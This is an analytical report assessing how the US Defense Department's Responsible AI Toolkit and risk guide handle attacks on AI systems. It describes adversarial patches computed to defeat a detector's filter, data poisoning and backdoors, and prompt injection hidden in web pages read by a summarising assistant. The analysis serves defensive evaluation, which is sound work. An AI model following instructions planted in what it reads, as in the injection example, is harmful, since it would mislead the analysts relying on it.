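The development and acquisition stage has no question on attack. In the CDAO's *SHIELD Development/Acquisition*, a team checks whether it and the vendor have budgeted for eleven activities, which include user training, routine audits and measures of operators' trust, but not attack testing. This omission may matter because the team reaches the testing stage after it has signed the contract, and a red team that nobody budgeted for is easy to call inapplicable. The team is also prompted to check whether the acquisition requirements cover access for model auditing, which would also help attack testers.

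Item 5.1.3 is the main question about attack, and the CDAO divided it into four parts. The opening words are "Has the system and its components been tested for robustness against", followed by a list:

- perturbations, "natural and adversarial";
- adversarial attack;
- drift in the data, concept or model, "or data poisoning";
- human error and "unintended or malicious use".

The SHIELD assessment improves on the Pathway's glossary, which uses a single definition of robust AI to cover both bad lighting and enemy action. It has a separate line for adversarial attack, so a team that has tested its detector only in fog can't honestly answer yes. But the CDAO joined poisoning and drift with "or". Drift can happen without an attacker, as when an army repaints its trucks, so a team that has tested only for drift could defend answering yes.

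The question is also weakly worded, because "Has the system been tested" invites a yes or a no, and a team can answer yes even if the detector failed the test. The CDAO worded the next item, 5.1.4, better, asking how the team has tested for performance, safety and security, which requires the team to describe its tests. But the item doesn't define security, so the team may well describe tests of passwords and encryption.

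Item 5.1.5, which covers red teaming, bug bounties and fuzzing, comes closest to requiring tests by an inventive attacker. A red team plays the attacker, a bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report, and fuzzing feeds a program large amounts of strange input to make it fail. All three can reveal failures that the designers didn't think of. The words "if applicable" let the project team decide whether to use these methods, and the item doesn't require a reason for leaving them out.

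### Two versions of the security question

Item 5.2.3 exists in two web versions. In the first, after the question about threat modelling, the CDAO asks, "Do you have the relevant cybersecurity and security approvals to proceed?" In the second, which is undated, the item reads, "Describe the security review process, and the authorization received after its completion."

The second wording is harder to answer with one word, and a later reader could learn from the description who reviewed the system and what they looked at. But the revised item no longer mentions threat modelling, in which a team works out who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. For the truck detector, this is when someone would ask whether the enemy may have captured a drone and copied its model. A team could now describe an ordinary network security review, attach the approval and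 answer the item in full without having considered a patch. Item 5.1.3 is the same in both versions.

The CDAO made a related addition to the second version of the ideation stage. It requires teams to describe their talks with the official who can grant an authority to operate, the formal approval that a defence information system needs before it may run. The CDAO states there that the approval is required. That requirement is a binding rule that exists outside the Toolkit.

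Item 6.1 in the CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment*, the question on operational testing, concerns whether the system works in its real setting and on its real hardware. The wording is the same in the second version. Neither version mentions an opponent, although the CDAO's own testers describe operational testing as taking place against realistic adversaries. A program could fly its drone over dusty roads, find 38 of 40 undisguised trucks, and truthfully answer yes.

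Item 2.5.4 directs teams to the questionnaire on responsibility flows, which is more specific in places. There the CDAO asks "Who is testing the system for possible adversarial attacks?" and who is watching for new threats. A name is a more useful answer than a yes because a superior can question the person named. The CDAO also asks whether the team has assigned roles for audits by the government or a third party. Of all the 2023 prompts that bear on attack, this one comes closest to an outside check, though a team may answer that it has planned no such audit.

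### Gates and the Toolkit's voluntary status

The CDAO labels certain items as gates. According to its guide, a team should address all the gates in one stage before moving to the next. The guide also describes a shortened edition, RAI Toolkit LITE, which contains the most critical elements, including the gates. On the web, users can filter the items to show only the gates.

It is uncertain which attack items were gates in 2023, because the public text of the first six stages has no gate labels. Items 1.5.5, 5.2.3 and 6.4.3 may have been gates, since they all concern approvals "to proceed". Nothing in the wording of item 5.1.3 suggests that it was one. The CDAO labeled some attack questions as gates in the generative AI version of December 2024, but that doesn't show which items were gates a year earlier.

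The label would have changed little in practice, because the CDAO describes a gate as a recommendation: if a gate is unsettled, moving to the next stage "is not recommended". The guide also leaves many gates for projects to define, including the measures and thresholds, on the grounds that they have the expertise to know what suits their case. That is reasonable for a threshold on fuel forecasts, where the team has good reason to want an accurate figure. But in attack testing, the team that sets the pass mark also benefits from passing, and the guide includes no instruction to set the mark before seeing the result. The CDAO promised a tool to ensure accountability for setting and passing the gates, and guidance on suitable benchmarks for common models.

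The Toolkit's guide calls it "a voluntary document and process" without "any legal or policy authority" of its own. The CDAO's announcement of the document version also describes a "voluntary process". The current home page, where the name is now the Reliable AI Toolkit, calls it a "self-assessment tool". Another CDAO page, apparently more recent, calls it the AI Assurance Toolkit and describes it as a "self-evaluation resource".

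The guide lists compulsory processes that SHIELD answers could support: a legal review, an application for authority to operate, or a review under the directive on autonomous weapons. The binding requirements come from those processes rather than from SHIELD, and their reviewers decide how much weight to give the answers.

### One detector, two tests

An invented example shows how much a yes to item 5.1.3 can leave unspecified. Two teams test the same truck detector. To defend against patches, a filter blurs fine, high-contrast detail before the image reaches the model. Both teams use the same 1,000 stored images, each with one truck in it, and the detector finds 950 of the trucks when nobody interferes. Both limit the attacker to a sheet of one square metre.

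Team A spends an afternoon testing an adversarial patch downloaded from a public library. The patch was designed years ago against a different detector, and it depends on fine detail. The team pastes it onto each truck in the images and runs them through the system. The filter blurs most of the pattern, and the detector still finds 910 trucks.

Team B has a copy of the model and knows about the filter. It first computes a patch against the model alone, and the detector finds 820 trucks with the filter on. The team then includes the filter in the calculation, so the search favours patterns that survive blurring. The new patch has broad, soft shapes instead of fine detail, and the detector finds 310 trucks. The work takes three weeks.

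| Test | Trucks found out of 1,000 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 950 | 5% |
| Team A, library patch | 910 | 9% |
| Team B, patch computed without the filter | 820 | 18% |
| Team B, patch computed with the filter | 310 | 69% |

Both teams can answer yes because both have tested the system against adversarial attack. If the project had required the detector to find at least 80 percent of the trucks while the detector was under attack, it would pass team A's test and fail team B's.

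The gap has a mathematical reason. Write h for the filter, f for the model, δ₀ for the library patch and S for all the patches that fit on the sheet. Let L be 1 for a missed truck and 0 for a found one, so that its average is the share missed. Then

E[ L(f(h(x + δ₀)), y) ] ≤ E[ max over δ in S of L(f(h(x + δ)), y) ]

because the worst of all patches does at least as much damage as any single one. Team A measured the left side and got 9 percent. An enemy cares about the right side, and team B has shown that it is at least 69 percent. Its true value may be higher still, since a cleverer team might find a better patch. A weak test can therefore reveal that a detector is fragile, but it can't establish that a detector is strong.

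More of the same testing would make team A's 91 percent result more precise, but it would still only show how well the detector handles one old patch. At 95 percent confidence, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points either way with 1,000 images and would shrink to about 0.6 points with 10,000.

Vassilev and colleagues recount how real defences have failed in the same way. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models can be opaque, their outputs are hard to predict, and small changes of input can alter what they do. A truthful yes to item 5.1.3 can therefore only mean "against some attacks", and a reader needs to know which ones.

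A yes answer gives even less assurance about poisoning. According to a National Academies study of AI testing for the Department of the Air Force, testing on data kept out of training can guard against some attacks, but testing for every possible backdoor trigger is intractable. A trigger made of black and white squares on a five-by-five grid can take more than 33 million forms, before the attacker varies its colour, size or position. The National Academies therefore turn to making such attacks hard to carry out, and to monitoring the system while it runs for attacks meant to degrade its overall performance. Such monitoring could miss a backdoor that hides only striped trucks, because it might barely affect overall performance.

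One general sentence about testing would be enough to satisfy item 5.1.3 as the CDAO wrote it. *Pryon's Guide to Responsible AI and the RAI SHIELD Assessment* contains an example. In it, the software company Pryon, which sells a system that answers questions from an organisation's documents, explains how its working methods match each stage of the assessment. Pryon states that its developers will already have tested the product to reduce the risk of adversarial attacks or model drift, but it doesn't name an attack or give a result. The guide is marketing, not a completed assessment, and Pryon may have done thorough work that it doesn't describe there.

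The CDAO could have distinguished the two teams by adding a few words to the item, asking what the attacker knew, whether the attack took the defences into account, and how performance changed. Team A would then have had to write that its attacker knew nothing about the detector and made a single attempt.

### What prompts and records can do

The questions still have some use. Many project teams know a good deal about image models but little about attackers, and they may first learn that they need to look into the subject from an item labelled "Adversarial attack". The items link to software for acting on the answers. The guide also suggests using the assessment as a teaching exercise, with a real or imaginary project. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) describes the purpose of responsible AI as turning values into actions, measures and benchmarks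 that fit the case at hand.

DIU's experience offers some evidence that prompts change what teams do. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes a case in which the worksheets helped a team realise that its system for reading X-rays could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. The team then tested the model on rare classes of image. This is the effect the CDAO hopes for, but rare diseases, unlike attackers, don't adapt to the software. Neither this account nor DIU's 2022 review includes a case in which the question on manipulation led a team to discover an attack. DIU also partly credited its own specialists for its success, and a team that uses the CDAO's web page alone doesn't have their help.

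There is a fair argument for keeping the process voluntary where it relies on questionnaires, which depend on candour. DIU found that some vendors were reluctant to hand over information they considered commercially sensitive, and it recommended that vendors be able to share vulnerabilities without fear of legal or contractual harm. A company that could lose its contract over a bad answer would have good reason to write a vague one. The argument is much weaker for trials by outside testers, who can count the trucks a system misses whether or not the vendor is frank.

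Time pressure also makes assessments less thorough. Johnson (2025), the department's chief of responsible AI, presented a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" that shows only the most essential questions. People are more likely to answer a short list, but its value for addressing attack depends on whether it includes item 5.1.3 or a similar question.

The CDAO also argues for keeping records. During development, it asks whether the team plans to use a traceability matrix, a table that links each version of a model to its test results. For the truck detector, this table would show that the team attacked the January version but never the March one. The guide adds that documentation lets a project under scrutiny quickly demonstrate its "due diligence". This gives managers a selfish reason to keep records, but it also gives them a reason to prefer team A to team B, because A's 91 percent would look better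 under scrutiny than B's 31 percent.

A reviewer who receives the exported file can correct for this by asking how the team ran the test. If the team also filled in the questionnaire on responsibility flows, the reviewer will know whom to ask.

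## The risk guide and the list of attack-testing tools

A team answering the SHIELD questions must still decide which risks deserve its time. To help, the Toolkit offers a risk guide, DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*, and a list of about 70 software tools for acting on what the team finds. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) presents the guide's risk assessment as the first step of a SHIELD assessment.

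### Six factors and six layers

Under DAGR, a team assigns each risk to one of six factors: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability (STOPES). The list adds operational and sustainability factors to an older checklist called PEST. Attack fits best under the technological factors, which cover the effects of a capability "being inoperable, compromised or operating incorrectly" and supply-chain risks to technology and security. A specialist would take "compromised" to include a poisoned model, but someone new to the subject might think only of a network intrusion.

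One attack can fall under several factors. DoD puts cyber risks in the software and hardware supply chain under technology, and poor performance by a supplier under economics. If someone at a labelling firm marks striped trucks as empty road, the team would record a technological risk if it suspected sabotage, but might record an economic one if it suspected carelessness. The choice affects the result because the team later adds up the scores within each factor.

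A second list, the DISARM hierarchy, ranks risks in the order a team should address them, from the lowest level up: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. DoD warns that a team cannot expect to control risks at the higher levels while those below remain, and that it must keep returning to the lower ones. In the SHIELD questions, the CDAO suggests using the same order to prioritise risks and says the ranking may help a team decide which incidents to handle first.

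This order suits poisoning, because a team that checks who collected and labelled its pictures is examining the stage where poisoning can happen. DoD puts data first for the sake of validity, reliability and less bias, and doesn't mention sabotage among its reasons. The order suits a printed patch less well, because a patch acts on the finished model and so belongs under security, the third level, or model operation, the last. An enemy has no reason to follow this order, and a team with time for only two levels could do both thoroughly and never get to the patch.

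DoD also asks teams to consider how risk changes over a system's life, how it can pass from one AI system to another, and how a system and its surroundings affect each other. These ideas apply well to an opponent. If drones start finding an army's trucks, that army has a reason to print patches that fool the detector, so the detector's success raises the risk of attack. A score from before deployment may be out of date within weeks.

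### Scoring a poisoned-data risk

To score a risk, the team first describes what would count as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence for its project. It then estimates the probability of the event as very unlikely (up to about 20 percent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) or very likely (above 80), and reads a score from a matrix. In DoD's own example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12, and the score falls to 4 if the event becomes very unlikely. Both values fit a simple product:

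R = p × c

Here p runs from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely), and c runs from 1 (minor) to 4 (extreme). The team then chooses to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, and scores it again to get the residual risk. Finally, the team adds up the residual scores within each factor.

Suppose the truck detector's team thinks there is a 40 percent chance that someone will try to poison the monthly delivery of pictures, which counts as unlikely (2). A hidden column of trucks could cost lives, so the consequence is extreme (4), and the score is 8. The team hires a second firm to relabel a random sample of each delivery before training. It now judges successful poisoning very unlikely (1), and the score falls to 4. The team treats two other technological risks the same way.

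| Technological risk (invented numbers) | Score before | Response | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | 2 × 4 = 8 | Second firm relabels a sample | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Enemy copies the model from a captured drone | 2 × 3 = 6 | Drone erases the model on capture | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Camera link fails | 3 × 2 = 6 | Spare link | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Sum | 20 | | 11 |

DoD lets the decision maker set the acceptable level of risk, but its sample rule requires that every risk score below 6, that there be zero risk of human and environmental harm, and that each factor add up to less than 30. No system that helps choose targets could meet the zero-harm condition. Judged on the two numerical conditions alone, the detector fails before the team's precautions and passes after them.

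The calculation continues if another AI system relies on the detector, such as a route planner that uses the detector's output to steer convoys away from enemy vehicles. The team estimates the strength of this dependency, for instance 60 percent, and multiplies the detector's residual sum by it. The product, 0.6 × 11 = 6.6, is called the derivative. If the planner's own technological risks add up to 5, its new total is 11.6. If the planner also influences the detector, perhaps by deciding where the drones fly, the team repeats the calculation in the other direction with a separate percentage. The CDAO prepares for this step at intake by asking projects to document how their AI capabilities will interact.

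### How far the scores can be trusted

DoD calls the ratings qualitative and describes its guiding questions as a starting point for discussion. A rough score is good enough for that purpose, because scoring makes the team name the risk of poisoning, argue about how bad it would be and choose a response. But the score becomes misleading if a superior reads the 4 as a measurement.

The lowest band of probability is very wide. Suppose each delivery contains 30,000 pictures, and the second firm relabels 5 percent of them and catches every false label it sees. If the saboteur plants 300 false labels, the chance that all of them escape the sample is 0.95³⁰⁰, which is practically zero. With only 30 false labels, the chance is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. Multiplying this by the 40 percent chance of an attempt gives about a 9 percent chance that an attempt is made and goes undetected. Both cases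 fall in the lowest band, "very unlikely", so the risk scores 4 whether the precaution stops nearly every attempt or misses a fifth of them.

The team could also reach 4 without taking any precaution, by lowering its estimate of the probability of an attempted poisoning from 40 percent to 20. Nobody has good statistics on how often enemies try to poison military training data, so a reviewer would find either figure hard to dispute. An enemy is also more likely to attack if the attack takes few resources and the defence is weak, so the probability is not a fixed rate like that of a camera link failing.

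On the same scale, an extreme event with a probability of 19 percent and a minor event that is almost certain both score 4, and both pass the sample rule. For the truck detector, a nearly one-in-five chance of losing sight of an armoured column would get the same score as a daily nuisance.

Adding up scores also penalizes careful teams, because the total depends on how finely a team divides its risks. Under the sample rule, a single risk can score at most 4, since the next possible product is 6. Seven risks that score 4 add up to 28 and pass, while eight add up to 32 and fail. A team that lists poisoned labels, a tampered pre-trained model and a doctored update separately will have a higher total than a team that writes "supply chain" once.

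The dependency calculation does not account for weaknesses that two capabilities share. DoD defines a dependency as one capability needing another to perform its function. Two detectors trained on the same poisoned pictures do not need each other in this sense, so neither adds to the other's total, but both will miss the striped truck. A commander who flies the two side by side as a safeguard gets much less protection than one would expect from the scores.

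A team can limit these problems by keeping the reasons beside the number. If an entry reads "4, because a second firm relabels 5 percent of each delivery", a reviewer can ask how many false labels this check would miss and whether anyone has tried planting some.

The method also does not specify what must happen if a system misses its thresholds. DoD writes that the team should escalate the fielding decision "appropriately", but does not name the official who receives the case or say what that official may decide. DoD describes DAGR as voluntary, recommended practice that does not replace mandatory guidance. Its questions are not "go/no-go criteria" or a substitute for an authority to operate. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna described a planned dashboard for monitoring risk across programs and portfolios. It would let people outside a program see its scores, though the program would still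 produce them.

### Is DAGR the security guidance the Pathway asked for?

DAGR formally qualifies as the product of line of effort 2.1.7, the Pathway's task on AI security guidance, because it is guidance and it includes security. Security is one of the six DISARM levels, and "secure and resilient" is one of the seven qualities of trustworthy AI that DAGR takes from NIST's risk framework. Treating security alongside other risks also has some merit, because a commander has to weigh the chance of a patch against the chance of fog, a late delivery or a budget cut.

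But the STOPES factors, the DISARM order and the scoring would work the same way for a project that faced no enemy. An engineer with a week to protect the truck detector needs to know which attacks are plausible and which defences work against each, and a scoring method can't supply that. DoD seems to have expected more specialised guidance to follow. It says that a cybersecurity profile, for example, may have different risks to highlight, and that later versions of DAGR may add questions and mitigations for particular profiles. The CDAO planned to develop DAGR into a full risk management framework with NIST in fiscal year 2024.

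A guide from another office, that of the department's Chief Information Officer, comes closer to what the task calls for. The second version of the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) came out in July 2025. It draws on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, and matches threats at each stage of a system's life with security controls. It includes poisoned datasets among the threats to acquisition and lists 23 threats to systems in use, including evasion, model extraction, the training of a proxy model and access to the physical environment.

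Even this guide is stronger on theft and tampering than on patches. It gives the same general mitigation for all 23 threats, with measures such as configuration control, encryption, scanning and monitoring. Like ordinary cybersecurity rules, these do little against a printed patch on a truck. The more detailed list of controls includes input validation, which might catch some crude patches. In its discussion of acquisition, DoD adds that AI needs testing in a realistic contested environment to ensure that mitigations work. Such a test could include real patches.

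The DoD guide refers readers to the Toolkit for guidance on performance, but the CDAO leaves many of the Toolkit's measures and thresholds for each project to set. A team could therefore read both documents without learning how many trucks its detector should still find under attack.

DAGR fulfils only part of the security task. It helps a team decide how much an attack matters compared with its other concerns, but leaves the harder technical work to other documents and the tools.

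### Six tools for testing against attack

DoD's *RAI Tools List* describes its roughly 70 entries as illustrations of the kinds of tools that teams should use for particular SHIELD activities. Six of them relate to attacks, but they serve quite different purposes, so a team that picks one at random could easily run the wrong test.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the IBM library that HEART is based on, covers the widest range of attacks: evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attempts to infer what was in the training data. A tester could use it to compute a patch meant to fool the truck detector, then plant striped trucks in a copy of the training set and see whether the team's checks find them.

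Foolbox, which began at the University of Tübingen, concentrates on evasion. It specialises in finding the smallest change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. The size of that change is a useful measure of how close the model is to failing. But the change is often a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, which an enemy can't easily add to a drone's view. A detector that resists faint patterns may still miss a truck covered by a large, garish sheet.

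Microsoft's Counterfit gathers attacks from other libraries under one set of commands. It can attack a model on someone else's server by sending inputs and reading the outputs, so it suits a vendor's product whose internals the tester can't inspect. It also suits security staff who know how to break into networks but have little experience with machine learning.

In Armory, the tester chooses a model, a defence and an attack, and the software runs them under fixed conditions so that others can repeat the trial. The team behind the truck detector could use it to compare the blurring filter with adversarial training on equal terms. But the department mistakenly lists Armory as a way to measure uncertainty on ordinary inputs, which is a different task. A tester looking for attack software may therefore pass over the entry, and a team that follows the description may measure the detector's uncertainty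 in fog and believe that it has dealt with attack.

APRICOT is a MITRE dataset of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken at various distances, angles and light levels. That makes it the most realistic of the six for testing against patches. However, its makers designed the patches against three particular detectors of everyday objects, and they aimed to make a detector report something that isn't there. An enemy hiding trucks wants the detector to miss them. If a truck detector ignores every patch in the collection, the team has learned about as much as it would from any other patch made for a different model.

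Alibi Detect, from the software company Seldon, monitors a model's inputs. It looks for outliers, drift and adversarial examples. One of its methods uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and in doing so tends to lose an attacker's fine adjustments. If M is the model and A the autoencoder, the software compares the model's answers to the original and the rebuilt picture:

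S(x) = D( M(x), M(A(x)) )

D measures the difference between the two answers, and a large value triggers an alert. The method was made for classifiers, so a team would have to adapt it to a detector that marks many objects in one picture. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can look for a patch that still works after the picture is rebuilt. Still, of the six tools, Alibi Detect comes closest to the Pathway's task on detecting attacks.

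| Tool | Best use on the truck detector | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Computing patches and planting poison | Tester must choose and tune a suitable attack |
| Foolbox | Measuring resistance to small changes | Small changes differ from printed patches |
| Counterfit | Attacking a vendor's sealed model | Queries reveal less than a copy of the model |
| Armory | Comparing defences under equal conditions | Listed for a different purpose |
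| APRICOT | Trying photographs of real patches | Patches target other models and don't hide objects |
| Alibi Detect | Watching for attacks during use | An informed attacker may evade it |

A sensible team would combine these tools. It might compute patches with IBM's toolbox, compare defences in Armory and run Alibi Detect on the fielded system, but it would still need a trial with real trucks.

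### What the disclaimers mean for a program

DoD states that listing a tool does not mean the CDAO, the department or the US government endorses or approves it. A program therefore can't defend a weak test by saying that its software came from the Toolkit. The list is also not exhaustive, so a team that finds a better attack elsewhere can use it and probably should.

The tools may age quickly. For the list, the CDAO drew partly on its own market research and a survey from fiscal year 2022, according to Johnson and Hanna, and attackers have kept working since then. DoD expects to replace many of the entries with tools it develops or buys itself, and it added 33 tools for generative AI in December 2024. The CDAO still calls the Toolkit a "Minimum Viable Product", an early version that it will keep updating, on a web page that already uses the Department of War's initials.

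The most practical disclaimer is that Department staff must still go through "normal approval processes" before they use any of the open-source tools. If a tester wants to run Foolbox on a government computer that holds drone footage, for example, someone has to decide whether to allow Foolbox and the other packages it installs. The DoD cybersecurity guide's priorities for AI systems include controls on authorised software and on software that users install themselves. Such caution makes sense because attackers can use a free package from the internet to get malicious code near a military model.

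This approval covers whether the software is safe to use on the network, not whether it suits the test. A defense program could get permission to use Foolbox, run it correctly and still learn little about printed patches. Approval also takes staff time, and a team close to a deadline may settle for the tools already installed on its computers.

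## The 2024 generative AI version: more questions about attack, some of them gates

On 11 December 2024, the CDAO released a version of the Toolkit for generative AI. It keeps the structure and much of the content of the 2023 version but has new and modified questions, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It also has a prescreening guide to help teams decide whether they need generative AI at all. Deciding against it can do more for security than any later defence. For example, an office that only wants to sort messages by the unit that sent them can use ordinary software, which won't follow instructions hidden in the messages.

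The 2024 version has more on attack than the 2023 version. Items 4.1.4 and 5.1.3, both about attack, are gates, which the CDAO advises teams to settle before the next stage. A better example for these questions than a truck detector is an AI assistant that summarises fifty foreign news pages for an intelligence analyst, where one page contains a hidden instruction to leave out troop movements.

### The guidelines and guardrails memorandum

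The new version applies the CDAO's guidelines and guardrails for generative AI. In 2023 the CDAO had only an interim document, which encouraged the military services to publish stricter guidance. Vincent, of the news site DefenseScoop, wrote at the time that further guidance would come from Task Force Lima, which the Deputy Secretary set up in August 2023 to study generative AI.

The CDAO sent out its guidelines in a memorandum of 12 July 2024. The memorandum is available only to authorised department personnel who ask for it in writing, according to a footnote in DoD's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Outsiders can read the Toolkit's questions but not the memorandum behind them, so they have to judge it mainly by those questions. This includes a company that wants to sell the analyst's assistant to the department, unless its customer shares the memorandum.

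The memorandum's guidelines apply to much more than chatbots. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes its list of the types of model at risk from the memorandum. The list includes language models, the diffusion models behind many image generators, and neural radiance fields, which build three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

The CDAO calls the memorandum guidance in its announcement, although the word "guardrail" suggests a firm limit and Radha Plumb, who then headed the office, spoke in the same announcement of translating "our rules" into a toolkit. The CDAO's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) says that the guidelines help the department's components identify and address risks. The memorandum came from the CDAO, not from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, and it isn't a formal issuance.

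Other offices have since given the memorandum more force. Since 28 July 2025, a binding DoD instruction has required public affairs staff to comply with the memorandum when they use AI, for example to draft news releases with a language model. The instruction doesn't apply to intelligence analysts, who are more attractive targets.

DoD also tells public affairs staff not to proceed with a generative tool until someone has tested it and found that it works as expected. This rule is much firmer than a Toolkit gate, although a test of ordinary performance would satisfy it. Staff must also report repetitive and unexpected outputs, along with the prompts that produced them, because repetition can indicate that someone has compromised the model.

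The Marine Corps issued its guidance a week before the generative AI version. The guidance makes commands responsible for ensuring that developers, system owners and users apply "appropriate risk assessment frameworks". It lists the Toolkit as one example, alongside NIST's risk framework and DIU's guidelines, so a command could arguably choose NIST's framework without consulting the SHIELD questions.

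### Gate 4.1.4: security while the team is building or buying

Gate 4.1.4 belongs to the development and acquisition stage, where the CDAO asked nothing about attack in 2023. Its twelve parts, (a) to (l), cover vendor security audits, tampered open-source models, poisoning, prompt injection and model extraction, among other subjects. The gate's timing is at least as valuable as its detail, because if a vendor refuses to share its security audit at this stage, the team may still be able to change the contract or find another vendor.

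If a company runs the assistant's model on its own servers, a security audit can establish who can change the model and whether the company records the changes. The auditor works outside the program, so the audit is better evidence than the program's own claims, though the company may have chosen and paid the auditor. The team learns little from such an audit about whether the model will follow an instruction hidden in a news page.

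If the team downloads a free model instead, it can check for tampering with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A match with the fingerprint on the publisher's website is good evidence that nobody altered the file in transit. But a publisher who has trained a backdoor into the model can still post a valid fingerprint for it. The team then has to rely on what it knows about the publisher and on tests that may well miss the backdoor's trigger.

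Poisoning is harder to investigate in a language model than in the truck detector, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text and may not disclose all of it. A program has more control over the examples it uses to adapt the model to its own work. The Marine Corps requires developers to set up a process for documenting the source and version of training data before they develop or fine-tune a generative model. If the assistant's team later suspects that someone slipped false reports into its examples, it can use these records to find the suspect batch, remove it and retrain the model.

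Prompt injection is the most immediate danger for the assistant, because an enemy only has to publish a web page. The team can strip out invisible text before the model reads the page, but an enemy can put the order in visible text instead, perhaps as a note to editors. Preventing the assistant from sending messages or opening other files is a more dependable precaution, because it limits the damage. The model may still follow the order and leave out the troop movements, but it can't mail the analyst's notes to anyone. Teams decide what an assistant can do when they design it, so a question about injection is more useful at that stage than in a final test.

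The harm from model extraction depends largely on what the program has added to the model. If the assistant runs on an unmodified commercial model, the vendor bears most of the loss from a copy. If the program has adapted the model with secret reports, a copy could reveal what the analysts know. The copy would also let the enemy test injections in private until one works.

The gate gives a team far more to consider than the single line on adversarial attack in the 2023 version, but the team still answers the questions itself. An outside reader could check a vendor's audit report or a record of training data only if the team chose to share it.

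### From "has" to "how"

Item 5.1.3, the main question about attack in the testing stage, kept its number but changed its form.

| | 2023 version | 2024 generative AI version |
|---|---|---|
| What the CDAO asks | Whether the team has tested the system for robustness against attack, among other things | How testing has established that the system is robust against attack |
| Shortest truthful answer | "Yes" | "With a public library of known attacks" |
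| Can a team whose system failed give a truthful answer that sounds like success? | Yes | Not if it answers the question directly |
| Is it a gate? | Nothing in the public text suggests so | Yes |

A "how" question requires the team to name its method, which a reviewer can assess, unlike a bare "yes". If the team answers "with a public library of known attacks", a reviewer who knows the subject will recognise that the test is weak and can ask for a better one.

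The new wording also covers the test's result. Suppose a team plants instructions in 300 web pages and the assistant follows them in 60. In 2023 the team could truthfully answer that it had tested the system. To answer the 2024 question, it would have to explain how the test established that the assistant is robust. It can't do that truthfully, so it has to admit the failure, avoid the question or mislead the reader.

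Asking how testing "established" robustness has a drawback, because no test can establish it against every attack. A careful team will qualify its answer, but the wording may encourage less careful teams to collect favourable evidence. The CDAO would learn more by asking which attacks the team tried and how many worked.

As in 2023, the CDAO doesn't ask teams to report what the attacker knew. If the assistant's filter blocks common phrases from known injections, a team can test it with 300 injections copied from a public list and report that it stopped 297, without mentioning that the attacker knew nothing about the filter.

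### What a team can still leave out

The CDAO included red-teaming as item 5.1.7 but didn't make it a gate. A team can pass every gate in the testing stage with a library of known attacks, without asking anyone to devise new ones. This is a serious omission for language models, because an attacker can rephrase or translate an instruction in endless ways, and a fixed library contains only the versions somebody has already thought of.

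In item 4.1.2 the CDAO lists activities that the team should budget for but leaves out attack testing, which was also missing from the 2023 list. The team may work through twelve parts on security in gate 4.1.4, then reach item 5.1.7 with no money for a red team.

Users may also "pick and choose" items. This makes sense because the Toolkit has to serve both an intelligence assistant and a program that suggests titles for slides. The Department of Defense describes the 2023 version similarly, as modular and open to users at any point in a project, though it recommends starting early and returning to the questions later. But a team in a hurry could read "pick and choose" as covering the gates too, which would weaken them further, since they are already only recommendations.

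No item sets a pass mark, and the CDAO arguably couldn't have set a sensible one, since any fixed figure might have been out of date within months. In December 2024, the same month as the generative AI version, the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) named security vulnerabilities and limited testing techniques among the problems that constrain the use of generative AI. The office also warned that new security concerns were arising faster than the department's older approval processes could handle.

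The CDAO could still have asked each team to set its own mark before testing and to justify it by the mission. Suppose the assistant obeys 3 of 300 planted orders, or 1 percent. That sounds low, but an enemy can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and one attempt on each of 200 working days, P is about 87 percent. To keep the yearly risk below 10 percent, the program needs p to be below about 0.05 percent, or one success in 1,900 attempts. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 5,700 attempts with no successes. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of order they had tried. A real enemy also learns from failure, so later attempts may succeed more often than early ones. A team that does this calculation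 may well conclude that testing can't show the system is safe enough, and that a person should check the summaries against the original pages.

The U.S. Marine Corps notes that generative AI can give different results for the same input, and therefore requires developers to repeat their tests regularly. An injection that fails once may work on the tenth try, so a tester who runs each one only once may underestimate the danger.

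The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes firmer rules, under which the CDAO would standardise safety thresholds in procurement and enable red-teaming before deployment. Contracts would apply those thresholds to vendors, which the Toolkit can't do by itself.

The CDAO has so far preferred to connect its questions to existing standards. In September 2025 Johnson listed additional features of the Toolkit, which included further versions for particular uses and a mapping to other requirements such as MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard. If a contract already requires a team to follow that standard, the mapping could give the team a practical reason to answer the matching questions well. But a safety standard deals mainly with accidents, so the mapping may give the team less reason to answer the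 questions on attack well.

### The red-teaming pilot in military medicine

The CDAO has itself organised red-teaming through its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program, which recruits large groups of people to look for faults in AI systems. The program ran an exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024 and a pilot on language models in military medicine that autumn. The department's announcement of 2 January 2025, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, describes two prospective uses: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, conducted the pilot with the Defense Health Agency and the office that buys the military's health record systems.

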